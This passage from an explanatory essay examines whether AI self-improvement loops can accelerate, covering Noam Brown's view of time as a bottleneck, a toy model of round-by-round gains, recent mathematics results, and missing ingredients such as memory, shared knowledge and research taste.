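The better a model learns the results of its own search, the less the same search can add next time. Similarly, Gwern writes that search without training "juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". The proposed solution is to use the improved model to search better, as AlphaGo Zero did, and to move on to harder problems.

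For language models, the difficulty is finding those problems. The controlled experiments described earlier worked best with problems slightly beyond a model's range, so a developer needs new ones for every round. If people have to write the problems or check the answers, the loop can run only as fast as they work.

### Time as a limit

Noam Brown doubts that AI will improve itself explosively overnight, because models now need so much inference compute to do their best work. If a model has to run for weeks to make one discovery, a series of discoveries will take much longer than a night. "Time itself becomes a bottleneck to what we can do," Brown said. New models also come out every two or three months, so nobody has time to find out what one can do when it runs for a year.

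When only part of the work speeds up, the rest limits how much faster the whole can get. Suppose 80% of a research project becomes 100 times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole project then takes about a fifth as long, and speeding up the fast part further would save almost no time. Brown expects the slow parts to shrink over time and lead to a gradual takeoff.

The toy model can also include how long each round takes. If each round gains 1.1 times as much as the last but takes 1.3 times as long, the total still grows without limit, but progress per month falls by 15% each round. If each round instead gains 0.9 times as much as the last and takes 0.8 times as long, progress speeds up at first, but the total still can't exceed 10, because faster rounds only bring the loop to its limit sooner.

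### Mathematics and research code

The strongest evidence that the loop already works comes from mathematics. AlphaProof trained on its own checked proofs and then found more, and by late 2026 models were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proved theorem also stays true, so later proofs can build on it.

These achievements are strong evidence for search and, where Lean checked the proofs, for verification, but they are weaker evidence for memory. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so those agents were not building on one another's theorems. The model may have learned from earlier verified proofs in training, but OpenAI has not published a comparison showing how much this contributed.

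Noam Brown's favourite example has the same gap. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, on a small budget. People then found that the already public GPT-5.5 could reach the result if asked for possible approaches and then told to pursue the promising ones. Brown guessed that an automatic version of this search would cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The internal model therefore did cheaply what would take GPT-5.5 an expensive search, as we would expect from Gwern's argument. But nothing here shows that it learned to do so from earlier searches.

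Research code is more directly connected to the next model. Brown called AI an "amplifying force" in the laboratories and gave an example from poker, the subject of Brown's doctoral work. Models made Brown's algorithms about 1,000 times faster, but they failed when asked for a better algorithm than any in the literature, even with a lot of time. AlphaEvolve also produced a real but small gain, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

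Jiang and colleagues studied how models improve a system on their own. Of 134 attempts to improve a proof-writing workflow, only 15 included a test of why the workflow was failing. Most of the others were quick fixes, and of the 51 quick fixes that were scored, 20 lowered the pass rate. The average quick fix still gained 8.7 points, compared with 14.3 for changes that followed a test. So this kind of self-improvement works, and more checking might make it work better. No published experiment has followed it for enough rounds to estimate r.

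### Other ingredients

Some researchers think the loop leaves out what matters most, which may be the underlying model. Noam Brown suggests in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that a model needs a certain level of quick, intuitive ability before slow reasoning helps it. He told No Priors that GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million of inference than with $10. He also thinks that larger models alone would become unaffordable before they reached superintelligence, so on this view reasoning and better base models depend on each other.

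Hassabis's list includes world models, which capture how physical things behave, and the ability to invent hypotheses. AI systems can play Go better than any champion, but Hassabis asks whether one could have invented Go or derived relativity from what Einstein knew. According to the forum post that reports these remarks, the list is hard to reconcile with a forecast of three to five years, because researchers have worked on several of the items for decades.

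Hendrycks and colleagues add visual reasoning and made-up facts to the unsolved problems. They also consider long context windows and document retrieval to be workarounds that hide the lack of real memory, and suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. By that standard, ReasoningBank's written lessons would not count as real memory. Yet in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, records in the context helped agents more than weight updates did, so a workaround may be enough for many tasks.

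Brown puts more weight on sharing. Brown argues that people can do far more than they could 50,000 years ago because billions of them have built on one another's knowledge, not because they evolved to be cleverer. AI models can do this only in a limited way so far. In Brown's argument, memory has a larger role than storing a single agent's notes, since many agents would have to find, trust and extend one another's results.

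Brown's other candidate is research taste, the ability to choose promising directions. Brown considered it poor in current models but improving with each release. Research taste is hard to gain through the loop itself, because a verifier can confirm a proof or a faster program within minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing.
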